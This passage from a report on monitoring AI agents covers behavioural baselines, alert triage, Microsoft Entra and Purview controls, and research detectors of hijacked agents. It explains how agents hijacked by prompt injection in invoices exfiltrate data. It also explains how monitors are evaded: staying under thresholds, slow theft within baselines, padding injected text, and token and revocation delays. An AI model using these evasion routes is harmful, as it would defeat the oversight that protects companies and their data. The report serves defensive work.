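The last two rows differ because healthy runs with unregistered recipients are more likely to be flagged. Such recipients might appear in only 1% of all healthy runs but in 20% of the healthy runs that the system flags, because new suppliers cause more disputes and disputes need more steps. A company that measured the rate among all healthy runs would expect 90% of its urgent alerts to be real, but only 30% would be. The extra conditions also leave more than half of the ten attacks out of the urgent list.

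Grouping alerts by agent type mainly saves time. Suppose 400 of the 500 false alerts come from a new model that has changed the behaviour of eight agent types. An analyst can review those as eight cases, which, with the other 100 alerts, makes 108 false cases. If the 9 true alerts are unrelated, the share of real cases rises to about 8%. If they all come from one poisoned document and form a single case, the share is under 1%, but that case is easier to recognise. Grouping can also hide an attack, so the system should list separately any run that differs from the rest of its group, for example by contacting a new address.

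*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), a conference talk about agents at the software company Salesforce, describes a system that reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. An analyst could check so few alerts, but their number doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A company can first respond to an alert in a way that causes little disruption if the alert is false, and take more disruptive steps when the evidence is stronger or the possible damage is greater.

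| Response | Effect on a healthy agent | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log the run for later review | None | Everything it could do before |
| Ask the owner | The owner loses a few minutes | Continue until someone answers, unless the system holds its actions |
| Limit the rate | Work takes longer | Steal data slowly, or send one damaging email |
| Remove a permission | Some tasks fail | Misuse its other permissions |
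| Suspend the agent | All its work stops | Use any access token that is still valid |

A simple calculation can set a threshold for each response. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, F the cost of responding to a false alert, and L the loss that the response would prevent in a real attack. The response is worthwhile on average if:

p > F / (F + L)

Suppose L is $5,000. If asking the owner costs $5 of working time, the company should ask whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. If suspending the invoice agent at the end of the month costs $2,000 in late work, the company should suspend it only when the chance is above 29%. An alert with a 1.8% chance of being real therefore justifies asking the owner but not suspending the agent. This calculation assumes that each alert is separate. In practice, an owner who receives 500 questions a day will soon approve them without reading,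 and asking will then prevent very few attacks.

The system also has to send the question to the right person. Microsoft distinguishes an agent's owner, who handles technical operations and incidents, from its sponsor, who is responsible for the business side and can authorise a suspension. If Marta started the run by hand, she may be the quickest person to ask, because she knows whether she requested a search of every supplier. The system should contact her outside the agent's chat, because a hijacked agent could change the question or answer for her there.

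Limiting an agent's speed or removing a permission can be more precise than suspending it. If the invoice agent could read only ten suppliers' records a minute, stealing 5,000 records would take more than eight hours, while an ordinary invoice would hardly slow down. Removing its permission to send email would stop it from leaking data that way but still let it match clean invoices. However, a speed limit would not stop one large payment, and removing a permission may leave a task half done.

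Suspending an agent is technically easy to reverse. In Entra, an administrator can disable an agent, which blocks all its sign-ins. Microsoft warns that the disabled agent keeps its permissions in the directory and can use them all again, without a new approval, if someone re-enables it. This is convenient after a false alarm, but after a real attack the company should review the permissions before re-enabling the agent. If all thirty copies of the invoice agent share one identity, disabling that identity also stops the 29 copies that are working normally.

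Sharif's draft allows a registry to revoke an agent's identity entirely, only for future events, or only for one type of event, such as payments. Revoking a parent agent also revokes every sub-agent below it. The registry issues a revocation only after someone has confirmed the misbehaviour, so revocation can't replace a quick temporary hold.

To make it harder for attackers to stay just under the thresholds, the draft also forbids publishing them to agents and recommends adding some randomness to the rules. If the limit were always 50 records, a hijacked agent could read 49 in every run. If the limit varied between 30 and 50, the agent would have to read fewer than 30 to be sure of staying under it. The randomness makes investigations harder, so the system should record which limit it applied to each run.

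### Detection delay

An agent can finish an attack before anyone sees the alert. In Sharif's example, 15 payments of $5,000 go out in half a minute, and a rule that triggers only after the fifteenth would prevent none of the $75,000 loss. A fixed limit of $1,000 per payment could stop the first payment.

Scoring time is only part of the delay. Suppose a hijacked agent performs eight actions a minute. Detection takes ten minutes, an analyst needs another twenty to respond, and the agent's access token remains valid for an hour after that. The agent can perform 720 actions in those 90 minutes.

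Microsoft's May 2026 documentation lists all of Entra's risk detections for agents as offline. Microsoft says offline detections in general can take up to 48 hours to appear in Entra's reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time detections. An agent taking 8 actions a minute could take 80 actions in ten minutes and about 23,000 in 48 hours. ai-era.pages.dev's *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* says that Salesforce's system processes data in batches, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours, and that the company aims to score actions in real time.

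*Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), another tracker, recorded a revision on 17 June 2026 that removed the preview label from the agent protection feature. The recorded changes don't include a switch to real-time detection, so the long delay may still apply.

The June revision also introduced Learning Mode, which suppresses behavioural alerts for agents that have too little history or have been inactive for a while. Microsoft says a separate detection looks for malicious behaviour during this time, but the revision gives no details of how it works. Learning Mode should reduce false alerts about new agents, but an identity that exists for only one run may never leave it.

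Revocation can also be slow to take effect. Sharif's draft allows organisations to rely on a saved copy of the revocation list for up to 24 hours in high-risk uses and up to seven days otherwise, so they could keep accepting a revoked agent for that long.

These delays matter less when someone can undo the damage, for example by correcting a wrong entry in the accounting system. Nobody can reliably recall an email containing bank details or a payment to a thief, so checking such actions before they happen is safer. By the earlier Good–Turing estimate, about 1% of the invoice agent's emails go to an address it has never used, so holding those for approval would delay little of its work.

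### How Conditional Access uses agent risk

Conditional Access is the part of Microsoft Entra that applies a company's rules when an agent or a person requests access. An agent has to obtain an access token before it can use a resource that Entra protects, which gives the company a chance to stop it:

1. Entra's detections contribute to a risk level of low, medium or high for the agent.
2. The agent requests a new token or refreshes an old one.
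3. Entra checks the company's policies. If one of them blocks agents at this risk level, Entra refuses to issue the token.

According to Microsoft, agent risk is the only condition available when an Entra policy targets agent identities. A policy can require a person to confirm a suspicious sign-in on a phone, but an agent can't do that, so Entra either issues the token or blocks it, as Microsoft Tech Community explains. Milder responses, such as a rate limit, aren't possible at this point.

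Microsoft's policy template blocks every agent with a high risk level from all resources. Microsoft recommends starting in report-only mode, which shows what the policy would have blocked without blocking anything. It warns that without a blocking policy, Entra can record that an agent is high-risk and still issue the tokens an attacker needs. Microsoft also manages its own policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents.

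Conditional Access leaves several gaps, which Microsoft describes in its documentation:

- **Existing tokens.** Entra checks the policy when it issues or refreshes a token. An agent that becomes high-risk a minute later can usually keep using its token until it expires, although some resources support faster checks for certain events.
- **API keys.** The policies don't apply to access that bypasses Entra. If the invoice agent uses an API key for the accounting system, blocking its Entra tokens won't stop it from changing entries there.
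- **The agent's user account.** A policy for agent identities doesn't cover the separate user accounts that some agents have. If the invoice agent reads its mailbox through such an account, the company needs a second policy for it.
- **Work on behalf of a person.** When Marta's permissions give the agent its access, the policies that apply are those for Marta.

The June revision in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* likewise attributes risky activity to the user when an agent works on that user's behalf. If a thief has taken over Marta's account, blocking it stops the thief without disrupting the agent for her colleagues. But if hidden text in an invoice caused the activity, Entra could block Marta while the same invoice could still hijack the agent when it works for someone else.

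An analyst's decision also affects later alerts. According to Microsoft, confirming that an agent is compromised raises its risk to high and triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents. Marking the agent as safe clears the risk and tells Entra not to flag similar activity. Dismissing the risk also closes the case, but Entra keeps flagging similar activity. If an auditor asks the invoice agent to read every supplier's record once, dismissal is the better choice, because the same behaviour next month might be theft.

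### Purview's Risky Agents policy

Microsoft Purview, a set of products for protecting company data, monitors agents separately from Entra. Its Risky Agents policy applies automatically to all agents hosted on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) says the policy raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds its thresholds. Administrators can adjust these thresholds or delete the policy. In January 2026, Microsoft planned to make the policy generally available by late April.

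Purview also has a "Risky AI usage" template, which looks for prompt injection and for sensitive information in prompts and answers. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* tells administrators to add each agent instance to such a policy themselves. Purview starts scoring an agent against the administrator's chosen risk indicators after certain events, such as the agent sending data out of the company, so a first theft may be over before scoring begins.

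The automatic policy would not cover an invoice agent that runs on the company's own servers. Even on a supported platform, the company would have to check that the thresholds suit the agent, because a limit that works for an assistant reading ten files a day may be far too low for an agent reading 2,000 records.

### What an analyst needs in an alert

In Microsoft's documentation, the details of a risky agent consist of its name and identifier, its type, its risk state and level, any sponsors, and the detections that flagged it. An analyst would learn from this that the invoice agent had accessed an unfamiliar resource, but not what it was trying to do at the time. A more useful alert could look like this:

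| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Match one invoice that arrived by email at 09:14 |
| Person | Nobody started the run by hand; the accounts team's developer owns the agent |
| Behaviour | Read 500 suppliers' records, then tried to email an address missing from the register |
| Baseline | Invoice agents in the German workspace, which read about ten records per invoice |
| History | 36,000 runs over six months for the type, two runs for this copy |
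| Peers | None of the other 29 copies did the same today |
| Recent changes | No change to the model, instructions or tools in the past 14 days |
| Response so far | The system is holding the email, and the agent's token expires at 10:20 |

Analysts can settle many alerts within a minute if they know the agent's task and who started the run. Reading 500 records is reasonable if an auditor has asked for a check of all suppliers, but not if the agent is matching one invoice. If a person started the run, the alert should name both that person and the agent's owner, because they may know different things about the run.

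An analyst needs to know the baseline and its history to interpret the score. The example above would be much weaker if the system had compared the run with only three earlier runs, or with a mix of invoice and reporting agents. The alert should include the usual range and the measured value with the score, so the analyst can judge whether the difference matters.

The list of recent changes should also cover outside tools and data. If the company had moved its supplier records to a new database that morning, that could explain why the database was unfamiliar. It wouldn't explain the email to an unknown address, so the analyst should keep that email on hold until someone has checked it.

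## What the evidence shows about detection and its limits

Researchers have tested several detectors on recorded runs of AI agents, mostly in simulations with planted attacks. They usually report the detection rate (the share of attacks flagged), the false positive rate and precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks). Because real attacks are rare, precision would usually be much lower in a company than in a test where half the runs are attacks.

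### TraceAegis

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a detector that learns an agent's normal sequences of tool calls. It needs only the log from a gateway that the calls pass through, with each tool's input, output and place in the order. It works in four steps:

1. Arrange the tools in levels, according to the order in which past runs used them. Tools that can come in either order share a level.
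2. Split each past run into short units that go from one level to the next.
3. Have a language model summarise similar units as a rule, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. Flag a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit. If every unit is familiar, have the language model check whether the run meets the rules' conditions.

The invoice agent would fail the sequence check if it made an accounting entry without first looking up the order. Emailing one supplier about another supplier's prices would pass that check but could fail the conditions.

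Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that files purchase requests. Each agent had 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs contained an unfamiliar, malicious sequence, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

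Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the runs without it. They don't state false positive rates, so the rates below are inferred from their precision, detection and accuracy figures, which imply a test with 300 benign runs per agent.

| Agent and language model | Detected by the model alone | Detected with TraceAegis | False positives, model alone | False positives with TraceAegis |
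|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Clinic, Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 93% | 52% | 36% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |
| Purchasing, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 86% | 5% | 1% |

TraceAegis detected more anomalies in all five cases, but in two of them it also flagged more benign runs, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more readily. The results also depend on the language model that writes and checks the rules, and they depend heavily on splitting runs into units. When Liu and colleagues removed that step from the clinic test with DeepSeek-V3, the false positive rate rose from 3% to about 49%, because the rules mixed up visits to different departments.

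Even at a false-positive rate of 3%, a company with 100,000 runs a day would get about 3,000 false alerts. The test also favoured TraceAegis, because it had learned from benign runs of the same two agents.

A second test used an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. The company's red team, whose job is to attack its own systems, planted 140 anomalies in the agent's sequences, and TraceAegis detected 132 of them. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had checked its findings. This test is better evidence than the simulated clinic, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the agent's benign runs TraceAegis flagged.

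### Metadata and content

TraceAegis reads the inputs and outputs of tools, which many companies would rather not store. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much worse a detector performs without them. Its main dataset was a public benchmark with 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which the attacker had changed a tool's input, its output or both.

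Zavrak reports AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The detector scored 0.64 on tasks it had not seen in training when it was given only the tool names, the length of each response and a hash of each input. When given the content of inputs and responses, the same type of model scored 0.92, and a simpler one based on decision trees scored 0.975. The simpler model detected 93% of attacks with a false positive rate of 7%.

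The gap is evidence against a baseline that records only which tools an agent calls, because most of these attacks left the choice of tools unchanged. It is weaker evidence against UEBA as a whole, because Zavrak's metadata left out measurements that a baseline can use without reading any content, such as the number of records the agent read and its usual destinations.

The metadata detector's score also depended on how Zavrak divided the data. It rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which task instead of what an attack looks like. This kind of overlap can inflate a weak detector's score.

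The content result may also be somewhat too high. The benign sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacked sessions came from a single model, so the detector may have partly recognised that model's writing style. On another benchmark, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.78 and the false positive rate was at least 21%.

### Rare attacks, new tools and new benchmarks

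*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis and Zavrak's detector. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then trained several detectors of their own on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic runs from five fields, such as banking and email.

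The detector most like a simple behavioural profile counted the calls to each tool and used ten other measurements, including run length and the share of calls that change something. Its AUROC was 0.88, but if 2% of runs were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real. If 0.1% were hijacked, the share would fall to 0.4%. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign runs and 39% of deliberately difficult benign runs, so a company whose agents often do odd but harmless things would get far more false alerts than the average suggests.

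Abbasi and colleagues also tested the trained detectors on unfamiliar tools, hiding tool names to imitate an agent whose tools had changed. With every name hidden, the false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the simple detector and from under 5% to 74% for a detector that read the calls in order. The second detector's training data had contained no unknown tools, so its response to them was arbitrary, and it pushed scores towards "attack". When the researchers randomly replaced some tool names with "unknown" during training, this detector's false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

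No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real language models, where AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. A detector based on word frequencies scored 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, but it had mostly learned to recognise the benchmark's wording. Five fixed attack phrases, which a real attacker has no reason to use, appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the benign ones.

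An attacker could also exploit what a detector has learned. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tended to have short tool results. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text cut the simple detector's detection rate from 77% to 3%. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent, but an attacker can easily add text.

### Baselines measured over time

All these detectors score one run at a time, whereas UEBA compares an entity with its own past. *Skynet* (2026) comes closer, because it learns from benign agent workflows alone and measures how far a new workflow departs from several kinds of normal work. But it compares whole workflows instead of following one agent from day to day. According to Abbasi and colleagues, its tests also draw benign and anomalous workflows partly from different sources, so a detector might learn to tell the sources apart.

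Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured baselines for individual entities over time, but the entities were people, devices and ordinary software, not AI agents. The study simulated a large company with about 415,000 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. The baselines flagged combinations an entity had never produced and volumes far from that entity's mean.

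On their own, the baselines found 56% of attacks and raised 317 false positives a day. That is only one for every 1,300 events, but still a lot of work for analysts. If analysts started with the highest scores and could handle only ten false positives a day, the baselines would find just 7% of attacks.

The same baselines were much more useful in combination with detection rules. Canale reduced the weight of signals that fire often:

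w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the signal's original score and f is the number of times its rule fires per day, so a rule that fires 90 times a day keeps a tenth of its weight. The system then added up the evidence about each entity and passed some of it on to connected entities, for example from a laptop to its owner. It found 71% of attacks within the limit of ten false positives a day. When the simulated company grew tenfold under the same limit, the share of attacks it found halved.

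Detection also depended on the choice of baseline. Large thefts from a database went unnoticed until Canale added a separate baseline for each account, table and hour of the day. The new baselines detected 29 of the 39 thefts.

The baselines had only a 12-hour learning period, compared with the two weeks typical of Exabeam's product, so a longer history might reduce the false positives. But the simulation had complete logs with every identity linked, which few companies have. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found the red team's activity within the limit only once.

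| Study | Anomalies | Was the test material new to the detector? | Did it measure a baseline over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Synthetic, plus a red-team exercise | No, it had learned from the same agents | No |
| Zavrak | Benchmark attacks | New tasks in the main test | No |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Synthetic and recorded benchmark runs | New tools and a new benchmark | No |
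| Canale | Mostly simulated | Some attack types were new | Yes, usually for 36 to 48 hours, but not for AI agents |

None of these studies measured how often a baseline raised false alerts over weeks of monitoring a deployed AI agent, which is what a company would most want to know before buying such a product.

### Figures from deployed systems

There appears to be no public false positive rate for any deployed product that baselines AI agents. A vendor may have given one to customers or in a less prominent document, but vendors generally describe what their products detect without reporting how well they detect it.

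The closest figures are for detecting exposed credentials, not suspicious behaviour. *ADR* (2026) presents a monitoring system that Uber had used for over ten months, with more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. The part that looks for exposed passwords and keys detected 206 credentials with a precision of 97.2%, which implies only about six false alerts. But finding a password, which has a recognisable form, is much easier than deciding whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious. Precision also does not measure how many credentials the system missed.

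Salesforce reports fewer than 30 alerts from 1.8 million prompts a day, so even if every alert were false, there would be fewer than one false alert per 60,000 prompts. The number of wrongly flagged prompts could be higher if one alert covers many prompts.

Vendors' claims about speed are no easier to check. In *Runtime AI Analytics*, a page by the agent-security vendor Zenity, Wise promises "root cause analysis in minutes" but gives no measurements. Wise does acknowledge the method's limits, calling fewer false positives only a potential benefit and advising customers to measure false positives and investigation effort themselves. Wise also says that baselines work best for stable, long-lived agents, because a frequently updated agent may change again before its baseline has settled.

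### Abnormal AI's survey

Security teams' own opinions are a weaker kind of evidence. In a survey by Abnormal AI, which Pogorelec reported in November 2026, 43% of respondents said AI agents would be their organisation's largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, more than three times the share for the next most common answer. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective.

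The answers are oddly divided, with few respondents choosing the options in between. One possible explanation is that only about half of the organisations keep baselines for agents, and the rest may have answered "not at all". By comparison, 76% keep baselines for users' sign-ins. About 72% also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. Non-human identities include service accounts that run the same backup every night, so this figure doesn't necessarily reflect confidence about agents.

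Pogorelec also reports that investigating unusual activity can take hours, whereas Zenity promises minutes. If each of 500 daily alerts took even one hour to investigate, the company would need more than 60 analysts.

Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring for agents, so it benefits from a survey in which many organisations say they lack such monitoring and many plan to buy it. The reliability of the percentages also depends on how many people answered and how the company chose them. Respondents rated themselves, and an organisation that has never tested its baselines with a planted attack can't know whether they are "extremely effective".

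### Sommer and Paxson's objections

The best-known criticism of anomaly detection is Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which is about detecting intrusions in computer networks. *AegisUI* (2026), a study of anomalies in agent-generated user interfaces, summarises their warning that detectors that do well on benchmarks often falter in real use, because benign traffic is messy and attackers adapt. Four of Sommer and Paxson's objections are especially relevant to agents.

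A false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be very expensive, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing. These errors are probably more harmful with agents. Agents act faster than people, so a missed attack can do more damage before anyone notices. Companies are also more tempted to respond to agents automatically, which makes false alerts more disruptive.

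Normal network traffic varies enormously, which makes anomaly detection difficult. This is less of a problem for an agent with one narrow job, and TraceAegis's best results came from agents with fixed workflows. For a general assistant, the problem is at least as serious as it was for networks, since every new request can produce a new sequence of calls. Abbasi and colleagues found an example of this when false positives jumped with unknown tools.

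Unusual activity is not necessarily malicious. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on employees' computers, compares an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections. The two differ only in the remote service they contact, so rules based on behaviour alone have to flag both or neither. The study argues that whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy, not on how it behaves.

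Agents have one advantage here, because an agent's task is often written down, while an analyst usually has to ask an employee what they were doing or guess. The written task helps only if the company keeps it with the alert and can trust that an attacker didn't write it.

Good test data is scarce. The shortage may currently be worst for agents, because the available benchmarks contain synthetic runs and attack phrases that make detection too easy, but it should also be easier to fix for agents than for people. A company can't ask employees to steal data to test a detector, but it can run copies of an invoice-processing agent in a test environment, plant hidden instructions in some of the invoices and count how many of the resulting attacks the detector catches. It can repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's model or tools.

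### Harm within the baseline

Better test data won't help detect an attack that looks normal in every measurement. Sharif concedes that the draft standard can't detect an agent whose behaviour is "permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious". For example, a dishonest developer could design an invoice agent to copy every invoice to an outside address, and sending the copy would be part of the agent's normal behaviour from the first day.

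An attacker who arrives later can also stay within the normal range by working slowly. Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day and reads an average of ten records for each, with a variance of 60. If the invoices are independent, its daily total of about 2,000 records has a standard deviation of √(200 × 60), or about 110. An attacker who makes it read another 55 records a day raises the total by half a standard deviation. CUSUM, applied to the daily totals with the settings described earlier, would take an average of 38 days to raise an alarm, by which time the attacker would have about 2,100 records.

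A volume baseline therefore limits how fast a patient attacker can steal but doesn't prevent the theft. It offers even less protection when the harm doesn't depend on volume. If a hidden instruction makes the agent accept an inflated price as a match, the agent still looks up one order and makes one accounting entry, as it does for an honest invoice. Reading the content isn't always enough either. In one of Zavrak's tests, a detector that read inputs and responses found only 21 of 57 attacks that changed only a tool's input, because an altered value can look much like a legitimate one.

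### Baselines, allowlists and content review

A company can cover some of these gaps with an allowlist, which names the permitted tools, resources and recipients and blocks everything else. It can also have a language model or a person compare an agent's actions with its task.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Unusual amounts, destinations and combinations, including attacks nobody has described before | Slow or small attacks, and harm that was there from the start | History, fairly stable work and reliable attribution |
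| Allowlist | Anything not on the list, from the first run | Misuse of permitted tools and recipients | Someone to write the list and keep it up to date |
| Content review | Actions that don't serve the task, even in normal amounts | Attacks with a convincing explanation, and activity with no recorded task | The task, the content of tool calls, and privacy safeguards |

Three attacks on the invoice agent show how the methods differ. If the agent tries to email bank details to an unknown address, an allowlist of suppliers' addresses blocks the email without any statistics. If it sends one supplier's prices to another registered supplier, the allowlist permits the email and a baseline may not flag it, but a reviewer who reads the message could notice. If a thief copies the agent's database password and uses it from another machine, the thief never talks to the agent, so there is no task or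 conversation to review. A baseline could still reveal the new network address or a rise in the number of records read.

In tests, content review detected hijacked agents well but still raised too many false alerts. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, uses a language model to check the agent's actions against the user's request and judge whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, much better than the detectors trained on AgentDrift. Using Llama 3.3, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs but also 17% of benign ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false positive rate fell to 4% on AgentDojo but was 31% on AgentDrift. Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate the monitor, so the AgentDojo results may be optimistic.

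*StepShield* (2026) compares a language model that reads an agent's run with a set of fixed patterns. The language model detected 95% of the runs in which an agent had gone rogue and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the benign runs. The patterns detected 86% of the rogue runs but flagged 78% of the benign ones. By the study's calculation, 60% of the language model's alerts would be real if 8.1% of runs were rogue, a rate it presents as realistic. If only one run in 10,000 were rogue, about one alert in 590 would be real.

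It therefore makes sense to combine the methods. An allowlist can block the clearest violations, a baseline can pick out unusual runs, and a language model can read only those runs, which reduces cost and the amount of private content it sees. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a model that checks an agent's steps during the run and stops the agent before its next step if it finds an error, although the system looks for procedural mistakes, not attacks.

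Canale's results show the risk of letting the language model make the final decision. The model removed 90% of the false positives it received, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks, and more when the attackers had written a harmless explanation into the logs. Canale then changed the system so that alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts and the model could close others only when it was very confident. In three simulations, this version kept 61% of all attacks with about six false positives a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it judged. In three further simulations, this version kept 57% of attacks, and the model dismissed four. For attack types that Canale had held back while tuning the system, detection fell to 17%.
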